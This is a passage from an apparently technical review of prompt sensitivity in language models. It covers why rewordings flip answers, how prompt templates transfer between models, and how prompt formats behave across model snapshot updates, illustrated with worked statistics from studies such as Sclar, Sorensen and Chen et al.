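With many possible tokens, the radius can even be largest where the model is least certain. Across 309 varied prompts, its correlation was 0.95 with the number of tokens the model was effectively choosing among and −0.40 with the margin. This happens because the radius limits changes in the probabilities, not in their order. If a hundred tokens each have a probability of about 1%, the top two can swap places after a change within the tolerance. The radius rose with the margin only among 360 prompts with confident predictions, where the correlation was 0.62.

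Even with a reliable radius, a tester would not know how far a rewording will move the state. In one case from Liu and colleagues, a model judged whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. It answered "No" with a probability of 98%, and the radius was 4.5, the largest in that case. After they added a solved example with a wrong answer, the model answered "Yes" with a probability of 85%. The misleading example was not a perturbation, since it changed the information in the prompt, but a tester could not have predicted from the large radius how far the new text would move the state.

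### Groups of words

Qin and colleagues look for the cause of flips in the way a model combines words. They hide some of the words in a question behind a placeholder, record the score of the correct answer, and repeat this for every possible selection of words. The score is $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. For two words, the interaction is

$$I_{\{1,2\}} = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

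The idiom "green hand" means a beginner. If the score were 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.3 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both visible, the interaction would be 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.5, which is the part of the score that neither word produces alone. Interactions among larger groups of words are defined by the same kind of alternating sum.

The interactions always add up to exactly the model's score. This is an algebraic identity that holds for any function, so it isn't evidence about how the model works. The empirical finding is that the largest 3 to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce the model's scores for every selection of hidden words.

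One question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made a model switch from the correct option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, which means this combination went from supporting the correct answer to counting slightly against it.

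To turn such changes into a metric, Qin and colleagues compare each large interaction under two templates, $I$ and $I'$, by computing

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|I| + |I'|\right)}$$

and average the results over interactions, items and pairs of templates. The value is 0 for an unchanged interaction and 2, the maximum, for one that changes sign. They applied the metric to 50 open models with five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. The averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B, so even the most stable model had large changes in its interactions.

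Models that answered more consistently across templates tended to have lower values. Values were also lower for larger models, for instruction-trained models, and when the prompt included solved examples. Dense models, which use every parameter in every calculation, had lower values than models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In each case, most of the improvement came from interactions among up to a third of the words in the input, which were already the most stable. Interactions among more than two thirds of the words were the least stable and hardly improved.

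This plausibly explains why better models still flip sometimes, since the usual improvements do little to stabilise an answer that depends on many words in combination. The method has two problems as a forecast for single items. When a model's answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign and only 3 to 7% stayed roughly the same, but most also changed considerably when the answer did not. A tester who treated unstable interactions as a warning would therefore flag nearly every item. The method also takes much more computation than trying the new wording. A question with 15 words has 32,768 possible selections, and the full calculation runs all of them under both templates. Approximations reduce the computation but still require runs with the new template.

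### Components that represent the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it most resembles. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", some heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words such as "cities", which name the task instead of the answer. On average, 73% of these task heads were the same whether the prompt described the task in words or illustrated it with solved examples.

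Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly. When activation is weak, a competing association can determine the answer. Asked for the producer of the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gave the film's title instead of "Dodge". To test whether weak activation causes such errors, Yang and colleagues took the average activation from successful prompts, amplified it, and inserted it into failed ones. This corrected some failures, and the share varied by task.

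Weak activation should make a wrong answer more likely, so the mechanism gives the direction of a change and is a better starting point for prediction than a ceiling on the change's size. But a tester still has to run the new prompt to measure the activation. The evidence comes from comparing groups of successful and failed prompts, which doesn't give the error rate of a forecast for one prompt. Those prompts also differ much more than two formats of the same question do.

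Researchers have also traced flips to smaller parts of the hidden state. *PSF-Med* collected 158 clear flips by MedGemma 4B on questions about chest X-rays, using only question pairs that a separate similarity measure rated as nearly identical. It then applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Feature 3818 was repeatedly among those that changed most between the original question and its paraphrase. In one pair, it went from almost inactive to highly active.

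A feature that stands out among known flips may still predict new ones badly, because flips can be rare. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports a flip rate of only 0.16% of question pairs on a standard test set, far below the rates in some other studies of this model. Suppose the feature jumped in every flip and in only 1% of stable pairs. Among 100,000 pairs, it would flag all 160 flips but also about 998 stable pairs, so only about 14% of the flagged pairs would be flips. Computing the jump also requires the hidden states of both questions.

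### Chaos and metastability

Another group of papers borrows ideas from dynamical systems, which change step by step according to fixed rules. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially even though nothing is random. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes text generation as a dynamical system in which a fixed rule turns one set of hidden states into the next. It compares the way the model stretches and folds these states to classical chaos.

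*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) traces rounding errors through a model's layers. In the early layers, small disturbances either grew rapidly or died out completely. Exponential growth can make even the last digits of a calculation matter. If a difference doubled at every layer, it would be about four billion times larger after 32 layers.

If rewordings behave in the same way, running the model may be the only way to learn their effects, which would help explain why so many predictors fail. But a rounding error is a far smaller disturbance than a changed word, so the result may not apply to rewordings. A tester also can't use it to predict which disturbances will grow.

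*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) studies a simplified model of attention that represents tokens as points on a sphere. It proves that the points gather in several clusters, stay there for a long time, and eventually merge, a behavior called metastability. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) finds similar clusters when each token can draw only on the tokens before it, as in most language models. Time in these equations corresponds to depth in the network, so the temporary clusters matter more in practice than the final state.

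These results describe how tokens cluster within a single prompt, so they don't support the idea that a rewording flips the answer by moving a token from one cluster to another. For the same reason, they don't contradict the growing distances that Liu and Chu measured between the hidden states of two different prompts.

The link to behaviour is also missing in experimental work. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) computes an index of metastability and related properties from the activations of GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019. The index distinguishes structured reasoning from repetitive output, but the paper leaves comparing the index with the quality of individual outputs to future work.

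### A theory that does give a direction

Kim and colleagues start from linguistics instead of hidden states. They borrow the concept of a frame, the background situation against which people interpret an expression. On this account, a model judging how two sentences are related should choose a label more often when the prompt stresses it. They measure this effect by comparing how often the model chooses the label under the framed prompt and under a neutral one.

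This predicts the direction of a change before the model runs. However, the prediction concerns the share of each label across many items, and it relies on a difference in emphasis that a reader can see. Two equivalent wordings have the same emphasis, so the theory gives no reason to expect any change between them, and it would predict no flips when a colon is replaced with a space.

### Phrasings that conflict in training

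In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) looks for the cause of prompt sensitivity in training. At each training step, a gradient indicates whether to raise or lower each model parameter, and by how much. Developers often train on several phrasings of the same examples and average the gradients. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each phrasing and compared them.

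In Llama3.2-1B, the gradients for different phrasings were much more similar than chance would produce, with an average cosine of 0.54. At least two phrasings had gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the parameters, but the datasets had about five phrasings each, and five unrelated gradients would have conflicting signs for about 94%. Averaging the gradients still reduced the length of the update by about a fifth.

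The thesis proposes two ways to merge the gradients without this loss. One, Prompt-TIES, first sets the smallest 20% of entries in each gradient to zero. For each parameter, it then finds the sign with the greater total size and averages only the entries with that sign. If three phrasings had gradients of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5 for a parameter, ordinary averaging would give +0.13. Prompt-TIES would drop the negative entry and give +0.45. The other method, Prompt-DARE, removes entries at random instead of the smallest ones.

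Sadrieh tested the trained models on 11 datasets of kinds they had not seen in training, each with 5 to 15 templates. The main measure was the variance of an item's score across templates, averaged over the items the model could solve under at least one template. On the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, merging roughly halved this variance compared with the other training methods. It lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama3.2-1B but not on Qwen3-0.6B. The advantage disappeared on two models with 8 billion parameters.

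Sadrieh attributes the failure to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The small models had full training and the large ones had LoRA, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from that of size. For small models, the experiment is good evidence that conflict between phrasings contributes to sensitivity. It offers a way to reduce flips but no way to predict the ones that remain. Lower variance also doesn't mean better answers. Sadrieh examined six especially unstable items by hand. The model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them, and on one item it was wrong every time.

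The thesis also tests a remedy suggested by the idea that models push equivalent prompts apart. Sadrieh trained the two small models to make the hidden states of the same example under different templates more similar than those of different examples. This raised the gap between the two similarities, measured at the end of the prompt, to 0.61 in both models, compared with 0.21 and 0.08 when the training targeted the end of the answer instead. The variance across templates did not improve, and on Qwen3-0.6B the score fell by 4.4 points. Bringing equivalent prompts together is therefore not enough to stabilise the answers. This fits the example with the angles, in which a short shift in the wrong direction can do more harm than a long one that is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

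### Why a ranking of templates can't settle individual items

Sadrieh's most important result for prediction concerns the pairing of template and item. The thesis measures it with two spans. The local span takes the gap between the best and the worst score that each item receives under any template, and averages this gap over the items. The global span is the gap between the average scores of the best and the worst template. The pairing effect is

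$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

If the same template is best for every item and the same one is worst, the two spans are equal and $\rho$ is 0. Suppose instead that there are two items, and that template A gets only the first right and template B only the second. Each item has a gap of 1, but both templates average 50%, so $\rho$ is 1.

Averaged over the datasets and models, $\rho$ was 54%. In this sense, the pairing of template and item accounts for 54% of the variability of individual items. The figure is not a share of variance in the usual statistical sense. It varied considerably between datasets:

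| Dataset | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 0.6 billion | Qwen, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (word meanings) | 80% | 78% | 93% | 51% |
| ANLI, round 3 (inference) | 77% | 77% | 88% | 60% |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 44% | 71% | 75% | 29% |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 21% | 7% | 18% | 15% |
| Average of all 11 | 57% | 53% | 66% | 41% |

HellaSwag is the exception because a few of its templates do badly on nearly every item, so a tester could avoid them. The larger model in each family has a lower average, but Sadrieh advises caution about the larger Qwen model, whose final layer did not change during the training.

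If a test has 100 items, and 50 of them are right under some templates and wrong under others, the local span is 50 points and a $\rho$ of 54% implies a global span of 23 points. If all items followed the same ranking of templates, the best template would be right on all 50 and the worst on none, a gap of 50 points. Because the gap is only 23 points, as many as 13 items could be wrong under the best template and right under the worst. On others, the best and worst templates give the same result and only a template in between differs. A tester who switches from the worst template to the best can expect a net gain of 23 correct answers, but can't tell from the ranking which answers the switch will break.

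More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Write the score of item $i$ under template $t$ as

$$s_{it} = \text{average} + d_i + q_t + c_{it}$$

where $d_i$ reflects how easy the item is, $q_t$ how good the template is overall, and $c_{it}$ how well the two fit together. A ranking orders the templates by $q_t$. For a particular item, template B beats template A only if $(q_B - q_A) + (c_{iB} - c_{iA})$ is positive. When the pairing terms differ by more than the templates' overall quality, they decide which template wins. Testing on more items gives a better estimate of $q_t$ but says nothing about $c_{it}$ for an item that nobody has tried, unless similar items have similar pairing terms. Merging the gradients hardly changes the picture. Across the four models, Prompt-TIES had an average $\rho$ of 50.5%, against 53.5% for ordinary training on shuffled phrasings.

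Part of the pairing effect may come from templates that push every answer in the same direction. A template that pushed every answer towards "yes" would help on items whose correct answer is "yes" and hurt on the others, which would raise $\rho$ even though a single number describes its effect. A tester who knew that number and each item's margin could predict the flips, much as Wang and colleagues could with a straight line when they added irrelevant text. WiC has only two possible answers and a high $\rho$, so this could explain part of its result. Sadrieh's measure can't separate such a general push from a true mismatch between template and item, because it uses only scores against the correct answer. To tell them apart, a tester would have to record which answer the model gave to each item under both templates.

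## Reusing a prompt tested on another model

Testing many templates on a new model takes time and money, so a developer may want to reuse results from another model. This works only if the two models respond to wording in similar ways. A template transfers if it ranks well for both models. Most tests of transfer compare average accuracies, and only a few recent ones look at individual items.

### How much two unrelated models would share

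Suppose a tester ranks 30 templates on each of two models and lists the ten best for each. If the lists have $s$ templates in common, they contain $20 - s$ different templates, and their overlap (IoU) is

$$\frac{s}{20 - s}$$

Two random lists share about 3.3 templates on average ($10 \times 10 / 30$), which gives an overlap of about 0.2, so an overlap that low is no evidence of transfer. The overlap exceeds 0.5 only if the lists share at least seven templates.

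Voronov and colleagues made this comparison for 19 base models (models without training in following instructions) on four classification datasets. They gave every model the same two solved examples. The overlap exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs of models, and it was often low even within a family, where models share training data and design. Individual parts of a template also transferred poorly between models. On film reviews, introducing the answer with "It was" ranked highest for Llama 2 70B and among the worst for Falcon 40B.

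The researchers chose the ten best templates because the tenth-best still reached about 90% of the best one's accuracy on average. Accuracy fell faster on two of the datasets, so a template could count as a successful transfer there and still lose more than a tenth of the best one's accuracy. Overlap can also make transfer look worse than it is. If 20 of the 30 templates are almost equally accurate, tiny differences decide which ones make the list, and a developer could lose almost no accuracy by borrowing a template even when the overlap is low. The accuracy lost by borrowing a template would be a more useful measure than the overlap.

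The best templates also changed when the model stayed the same. Voronov and colleagues compared three methods of getting a label from a model's probabilities. One picks the most probable label, another first corrects the probabilities for the model's bias towards some labels, and the third picks the label that makes the input text most probable. Between pairs of these methods, the overlap in best templates averaged between 0.23 and 0.54, depending on the dataset, with the lowest figure barely above chance. Adding solved examples could also reorder the templates. A ranking of templates is therefore specific to the whole setup, and a developer who changes the model usually changes other parts as well.

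In experiments by Gonen and colleagues, the prompt rankings for OPT and Bloom agreed somewhat. Their top-ten lists shared about three prompts, compared with about one for two random lists.

### When the format decides which model is better

Sclar and colleagues tested whether changing a prompt's format can change which of two models is more accurate. They took cases in which one model beat the other by at least two percentage points under one format, and checked how often the other model led by at least two points under a different format. The probability of such a reversal was 0.141 for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Each reversal shifts the gap between the models by at least four points, so the change of format must have affected their accuracies differently.

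Both results were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals between the two LLaMA models and in 47% of those between the other pair. The test counted the items, out of 1,000, that only one of the two models got right. Chance in the selection of items therefore cannot explain most of the LLaMA reversals, but faulty marking could, because a marking error that depends on the format would recur on any sample. These results come from probability ranking, the kind of scoring that made model rankings unstable in the tests by Hua and colleagues.

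A reversal shows that the comparison between models depends on the format, but a developer who wants to reuse a format needs to know whether the better of two formats on one model is also better on another. Sclar and colleagues tested this directly. The last column below converts their percentages into Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus one.

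| Models | Pairs of formats in the same order | Kendall's tau (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B | 57.5% | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B | 55.9% | 0.12 |
| Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version | 61.1% | 0.22 |
| Unrelated rankings | 50% | 0 |

Choosing between two formats by their results on the other model would identify the better one about 60% of the time. The comparison includes formats with almost the same accuracy, whose order is partly luck, so the order probably holds more often when the difference is large. The last pair of models differs mainly in instruction training, yet nearly 40% of the pairs of formats changed order between them.

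### Agreement on paraphrases

Cao and colleagues asked whether models agree about paraphrases of a single request, using the eleven wordings of each request in RobustAlpacaEval. They ranked the wordings for each model by the quality of its responses and measured agreement with Kendall's W. For $k$ models and $n$ wordings, let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that wording $i$ received from all the models, and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Then

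$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{k^2(n^3 - n)}$$

If every model ranks the wordings identically, the sums are as far apart as possible and $W$ is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the sums still differ by luck, and $W$ averages $1/k$ instead of 0. The baseline is therefore 0.5 for two models but only 0.14 for seven, which makes values for groups of different sizes hard to compare. Without ties, converting $W$ into the average rank correlation between pairs of models solves this problem:

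$$\bar r = \frac{kW - 1}{k - 1}$$

The conversion gives 0 for unrelated rankings, whatever the number of models. The last two columns are calculations from the published values of $W$.

| Models | Published W | W for unrelated rankings | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |
| Three Llama models | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
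| Llama, Gemma and Mistral, about 7 billion parameters each | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |

Cao and colleagues describe the consistency within model families as moderate, and suggest that Gemma's is slightly higher because the family has only two sizes. Chance would produce most of this consistency. After the conversion, the two Gemma models agree with each other no more than three models from different companies do, and the Llama models agree only slightly more.

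Cao and colleagues' labels for $W$ are misleading for the same reason. They call a value of at least 0.5 strong agreement, and 64% of requests reached it for the Gemma models. But for two models, a $W$ of 0.5 is a correlation of zero, so unrelated rankings would reach it about half the time. Another 8% of requests fell between 0.1 and 0.3, which they call weak agreement. Those values correspond to correlations between −0.8 and −0.4, so the two models tended to do well on opposite wordings.

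With about 100 requests, average correlations of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. They may also understate the true agreement between models, because the scores are noisy. If only half of the variation in each model's scores came from the wording, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.2 would help little in choosing a paraphrase.

Agreement on the single worst wording was also close to chance. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording for 13% of requests, compared with 1 in 11, or 9%, by chance. The three Llama models had the same one for 2%, compared with 0.8% by chance. All seven models almost never had the same worst wording, but that would also be true by chance, so it is little evidence either way.

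Tests on another model could still help if the same requests are sensitive on both models, even if different wordings cause the failures. Cao and colleagues call a request sensitive if the gap between its best and worst wording exceeds a threshold, such as 50 points. Across all pairs of models, the sets of sensitive requests had an average overlap below 0.2, though the overlap was higher within model families. It fell as the threshold rose, and they conclude that each model's most sensitive requests are often unique to it. But a higher threshold leaves fewer sensitive requests, so the overlap would fall even if the models' agreement stayed the same. If a share $q$ of requests is sensitive for each model, unrelated sets have an overlap of about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.33 when half the requests are sensitive and 0.05 when a tenth are.

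### An effect without any answers to mark

The order of solved examples also transfers poorly between models. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022) ranked different orders on a model with 2.7 billion parameters and on one with 175 billion, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.05 (cited in Vera Zúñiga, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, 2026). One order scored 88.7% on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another.

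All these studies grade answers, so faulty grading could explain some of the disagreement between models. Vera Zúñiga's own experiment avoids this problem because it has no task. It starts from two random tokens, adds the model's most probable next token, and repeats this using only the last two tokens each time. Some runs end up repeating the same token forever. The experiment measures the share of 96 starting pairs that end this way, with and without a fixed nine-token text in front.

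One such text, a fragment of a table of contents, raised the share from 21% to 98% for Falcon3-1B and from 33% to 100% for Minerva-3B, but lowered it to almost zero for four other models, which had started between 43% and 57%. A second text raised the share to 98% for Qwen1.5-1.8B, although the first text had lowered it for that model. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the combination of text and model. Vera Zúñiga proposed several simpler explanations, such as the length of the text or whether it was prose, but withdrew each one after testing more models or texts.

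This makes it less likely that scoring alone creates the differences between models. But it is weak evidence about ordinary prompts, because the models are small and the input is mostly random. When the models were given the last 16 tokens instead of the last two, four of the six had no runs that settled on one token, even without the added text.

### Borrowing an optimized prompt

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on more recent models, using 11 from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The task was the third round of ANLI, in which a model decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. A program called GEPA repeatedly revised the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text) to improve each model's accuracy. The researchers then gave each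 model the prompts GEPA had optimized for the other ten.

Reusing a prompt optimized for another model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points compared with the original, unoptimized prompt. The effect also depended on direction, so one model's prompt could help a second model even when the second model's prompt didn't help the first.

On average, a model gave the same answer under a borrowed prompt as under its original prompt for 90.4% of the items. With 400 items, that means about 38 answers changed, with a net loss of about six correct ones. If every change was between a right and a wrong answer, about 22 answers became wrong and about 16 became right. The exception was Qwen 2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, which kept only 54% of its answers under the prompt optimized for Llama 4 Maverick.

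GEPA may add or change instructions, so these prompts are not strictly perturbations, but here too far more answers changed than one would expect from the small change in accuracy.

Chlenski and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the direction of these changes by comparing, for each item, the gap between the two models' original scores with the shift that the borrowed prompt caused in the recipient model's score. The correlation averaged 0.71 for Qwen 2.5-14B, which they interpret as its answers moving towards those of the model the prompt came from. For GPT-4o it was about zero. Part of the correlation for Qwen may be a product of the calculation, because both quantities subtract the recipient's original score. A prompt that merely made the recipient less confident about every item could also produce a positive correlation.

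### An open model as a stand-in

A tester who cannot see inside a commercial model might try a new wording on an open model. If the new wording shifted both models' margins in the same way, the tester could measure the commercial model's margin under the old wording, add the open model's shift, and predict that the answer would change wherever the sum was negative.

Chlenski and colleagues gave all 11 models the same ten alternative system prompts and recorded how each prompt shifted the margin on every item. On average, one model's shifts accounted for only 9% of the variation in another's shifts, while its margins accounted for 48% of the variation in the other's margins. The difference was extreme for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, at under 10% for shifts and 84% for margins. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers with nearly the same confidence and still respond differently to a new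 prompt.

Noise probably explains little of this. On another dataset, BoolQ, the researchers ran every model five times, and the margins of both GPT models correlated at 0.99 or more between runs.

In a second experiment, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the BoolQ prompts and measured the effect inside five open models. The distance that the final hidden state moved in one model typically accounted for 84% of the variation in another. The figure was only 20% for the angle between this movement and the direction that separates "true" from "false". When the researchers deleted single words instead, the figures fell to 54% for distance and 2% for angle. Deleting text removes information, so it is a stronger intervention than rewording. But if rewordings behave like small deletions, another model can help to estimate how far the hidden state will move, but not at what angle.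 The angle determines whether the answer changes when the margin between "true" and "false" is small.

Even where models agree on distance, much of that agreement comes from the structure of the prompt. In every model, deleting an instruction has a different effect from deleting a sentence of the passage. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled the distances among sentences with the same role and position, one model's distances still accounted for 68% of the variation in another's.

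A tester with a limited budget could still start by rewording the sentences that an open model depends on most, without relying on that model to predict the result. For a third of the BoolQ prompts, one sentence of the passage clearly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer more than the rest. In 82% of these prompts, that sentence also mattered most to GPT-4o, compared with 29% by chance. On the remaining prompts, the two models shared a most important sentence 47% of the time.

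### Evidence that prompts do transfer

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in an older study, *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*. They wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets and ran them on eight models, from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. They then chose a template using one model and measured that template's accuracy on another. To compare datasets, they rescaled the accuracies so that 0 was the average of the 20 templates and 100 was the best. Averaged over the datasets, the chosen template did worse than the average template in only one of the 64 combinations of models.

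In eight of the 64 combinations, a model used a template chosen with its own outputs, which leaves 56 real transfers. If templates did not transfer, roughly half of those should have been negative. The combinations are not independent, since a single template that suited every model would count many times, but the result is still good evidence that borrowing a template beats picking one at random. Scores were most consistently high when one of the largest models was used to choose the template or answer the questions.

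*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed et al., 2023) describes strings that look like gibberish to a person but make a model respond much as it does to an ordinary prompt. The researchers found these "evil twins" by optimization on one model, and the strings also worked on others. Models must therefore share some ways of processing text, including text that no person would write. But the finding concerns a prompt's general effect, so two models that respond to the same evil twin could still change their answers to different items.

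### Better than average without being the best

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible because the studies define success differently. Sorensen and colleagues count any template above the average as a success, while Voronov and colleagues require it to be among the ten best of 30 on both models.

Suppose the accuracies of 20 templates follow a normal distribution on each of two models, with a correlation of $r$ between the models. The best template on each model is on average 1.87 standard deviations above that model's mean. On the second model, the first model's best template is on average only $1.87r$ standard deviations above the mean, so reusing it closes a fraction $r$ of the gap between the average template and the best.

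| Correlation between the models | Average share of the gap closed | Chance of beating the average template |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | about 58% |
| 0.3 | 30% | about 72% |
| 0.5 | 50% | about 86% |
| 0.8 | 80% | about 98% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the borrowed template is nearly always a reasonable choice, but it gives up half of the possible improvement. Averaging over eight datasets makes negative scores rarer, so even with a correlation of 0.4, about 99% of the averages would be positive. Finding only one negative score in 64 therefore doesn't show that the correlation is high, let alone that one template is best everywhere.

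The choice of templates probably explains why some studies find more transfer than others. Suppose a template's accuracy on a model is the sum of a quality that all models share and a part specific to that model. The correlation between two models is then

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of the shared part}}{\text{variance of the shared part} + \text{variance of the specific part}}$$

Sorensen and colleagues deliberately made their templates as different as possible, presenting items as exam questions, conversations between friends or Python code. Some of these formats may well work better than others for every model. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 10 points and the specific part 5, the correlation is 0.8. Sclar and colleagues changed only separators, capitals and similar details, which are unlikely to affect every model in the same way. If the standard deviation of the shared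 part falls to 2 points and that of the specific part stays at 5, the correlation is 0.14.

These numbers are illustrative, and no study appears to have varied the range of templates while keeping the models and scoring fixed. Still, they suggest that it is reasonable to drop a template that did badly on several other models. Ranking the remaining templates requires tests on the new model, especially if they differ only in formatting.

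### Adapting a prompt to the new model

Instead of reusing a prompt unchanged, one can adapt it to the new model. Vera Zúñiga mentions that Wang and colleagues (2025) call the loss from moving an optimized prompt to another model "model drifting". Zúñiga also mentions that MAPO, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues (2023), treats the best prompt as specific to each model. The direct solution is to run an optimizer such as GEPA again on the new model, but this requires labelled examples and many runs.

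The selection method that Sorensen and colleagues propose is cheaper, since it needs no correct answers. It picks the template with the highest mutual information between the items and the model's answers:

$$I = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities after averaging them over all items, which is high if the model uses every answer about equally often. The second is the average of the entropies for each item, which is low if the model is confident. Suppose that under template A, a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% on half of the items and 10% on the rest. It is confident on each item but uses both answers equally often overall, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Under template B, the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% on every item. It is just as confident, but its answers do not depend on the items, so the mutual information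 is zero.

On the largest GPT-3, this method closed 90% of the gap between the average template and the best, and it found the best template on three of the eight datasets. Even with only two unlabelled items, it chose a template that performed well above the average. A developer could therefore run the old templates on a handful of items with the new model and choose again. The method was less reliable on smaller models for half of the datasets. A model's answers can also be confident and balanced but wrong, so a developer should check the chosen template against some correct answers.

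The calculation also requires the model's probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families from their study because the providers did not give users these probabilities. Estimating them by repeated sampling would remove much of the saving.

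## Keeping a prompt when the model is updated

Developers who want to stay with the same model still have to change versions, because providers release new ones and retire the old. Many commercial models come as snapshots, which are dated versions that the provider keeps fixed. Two snapshots of one model usually have more in common than models from different companies, and prompts sometimes carry over more reliably between them. However, an update can also reverse which prompt works best.

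### The same content in four formats

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares the same prompts written in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. Markdown marks headings with number signs, YAML arranges the content as labelled lists, and JSON encloses it in quotation marks and braces. The paper tests two June 2023 variants of GPT-3.5 and two GPT-4 snapshots, from June and November 2023.

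For each model and benchmark, the study collected the formats whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The overlap between these sets was above 0.7 for the two GPT-3.5 variants, but often below 0.2 between different model series. With four formats, a value below 0.2 means the two models had no best format in common, which would happen by chance three times out of four if each had a single best format.

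The scores themselves are more informative. These are the shares of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks with automatic tests:

| Format | GPT-3.5, June | GPT-3.5 (longer input), June | GPT-4, June | GPT-4, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40.2% | 37.2% | 76.2% | 82.9% |
| Markdown | 54.3% | 48.2% | 75.6% | 86.6% |
| YAML | 42.7% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 85.4% |
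| JSON | 59.8% | 57.9% | 22.0% | 86.6% |

JSON was the best format for GPT-3.5. A developer who chose it for that reason and then moved to the June GPT-4 snapshot would have seen the score fall from 60% to 22%, although the new model did better than GPT-3.5 in every other format. The next update, the November snapshot, solved between 136 and 142 problems in every format, including JSON, with no statistically significant difference between its best and worst formats.

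When He and colleagues examined the outputs behind the 22%, they found that the June snapshot had usually written out its reasoning and stopped before producing any code, so even a more lenient parser would usually have had nothing to run. They suggest this is connected to the "laziness" that OpenAI said it had fixed in a January 2024 snapshot. That fix can't explain the improvement, because the November snapshot already handled the JSON prompts well.

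On MMLU, the same update lowered accuracy with JSON from 77.8% to 73.9%, while accuracy with the other three formats stayed at about 81%. Because the update had removed JSON's weakness on programming tasks, results on those tasks would have been a misleading guide to choosing a format for multiple-choice questions.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

The best-known study of updates is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

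Much of the dispute over the study concerns how to score these replies. The prompt asked for code only, but the June snapshot put Markdown formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on the first version of the study, objects that this scoring counted the extra text against the newer model and ignored whether the code was correct. The revised study also gives results with the extra text removed:

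| Model | Scoring | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reply as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | Code only | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Reply as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Code only | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's programming had improved, and the 42-point fall came entirely from the scoring. The change in its replies would still have been a failure for a product that ran them directly. A similar problem affected a test that asked for "yes or no" in square brackets, where GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June snapshot used the brackets but consistently wrote the answer with a capital letter. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the software that reads the answer.

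The commentary also questions a test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. All 500 numbers in the first version were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The March snapshot also answered "prime" for almost all of 500 composite numbers with no factors below 30, while the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The March snapshot correctly classified 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, whereas the June snapshot answered "composite" for nearly every number.

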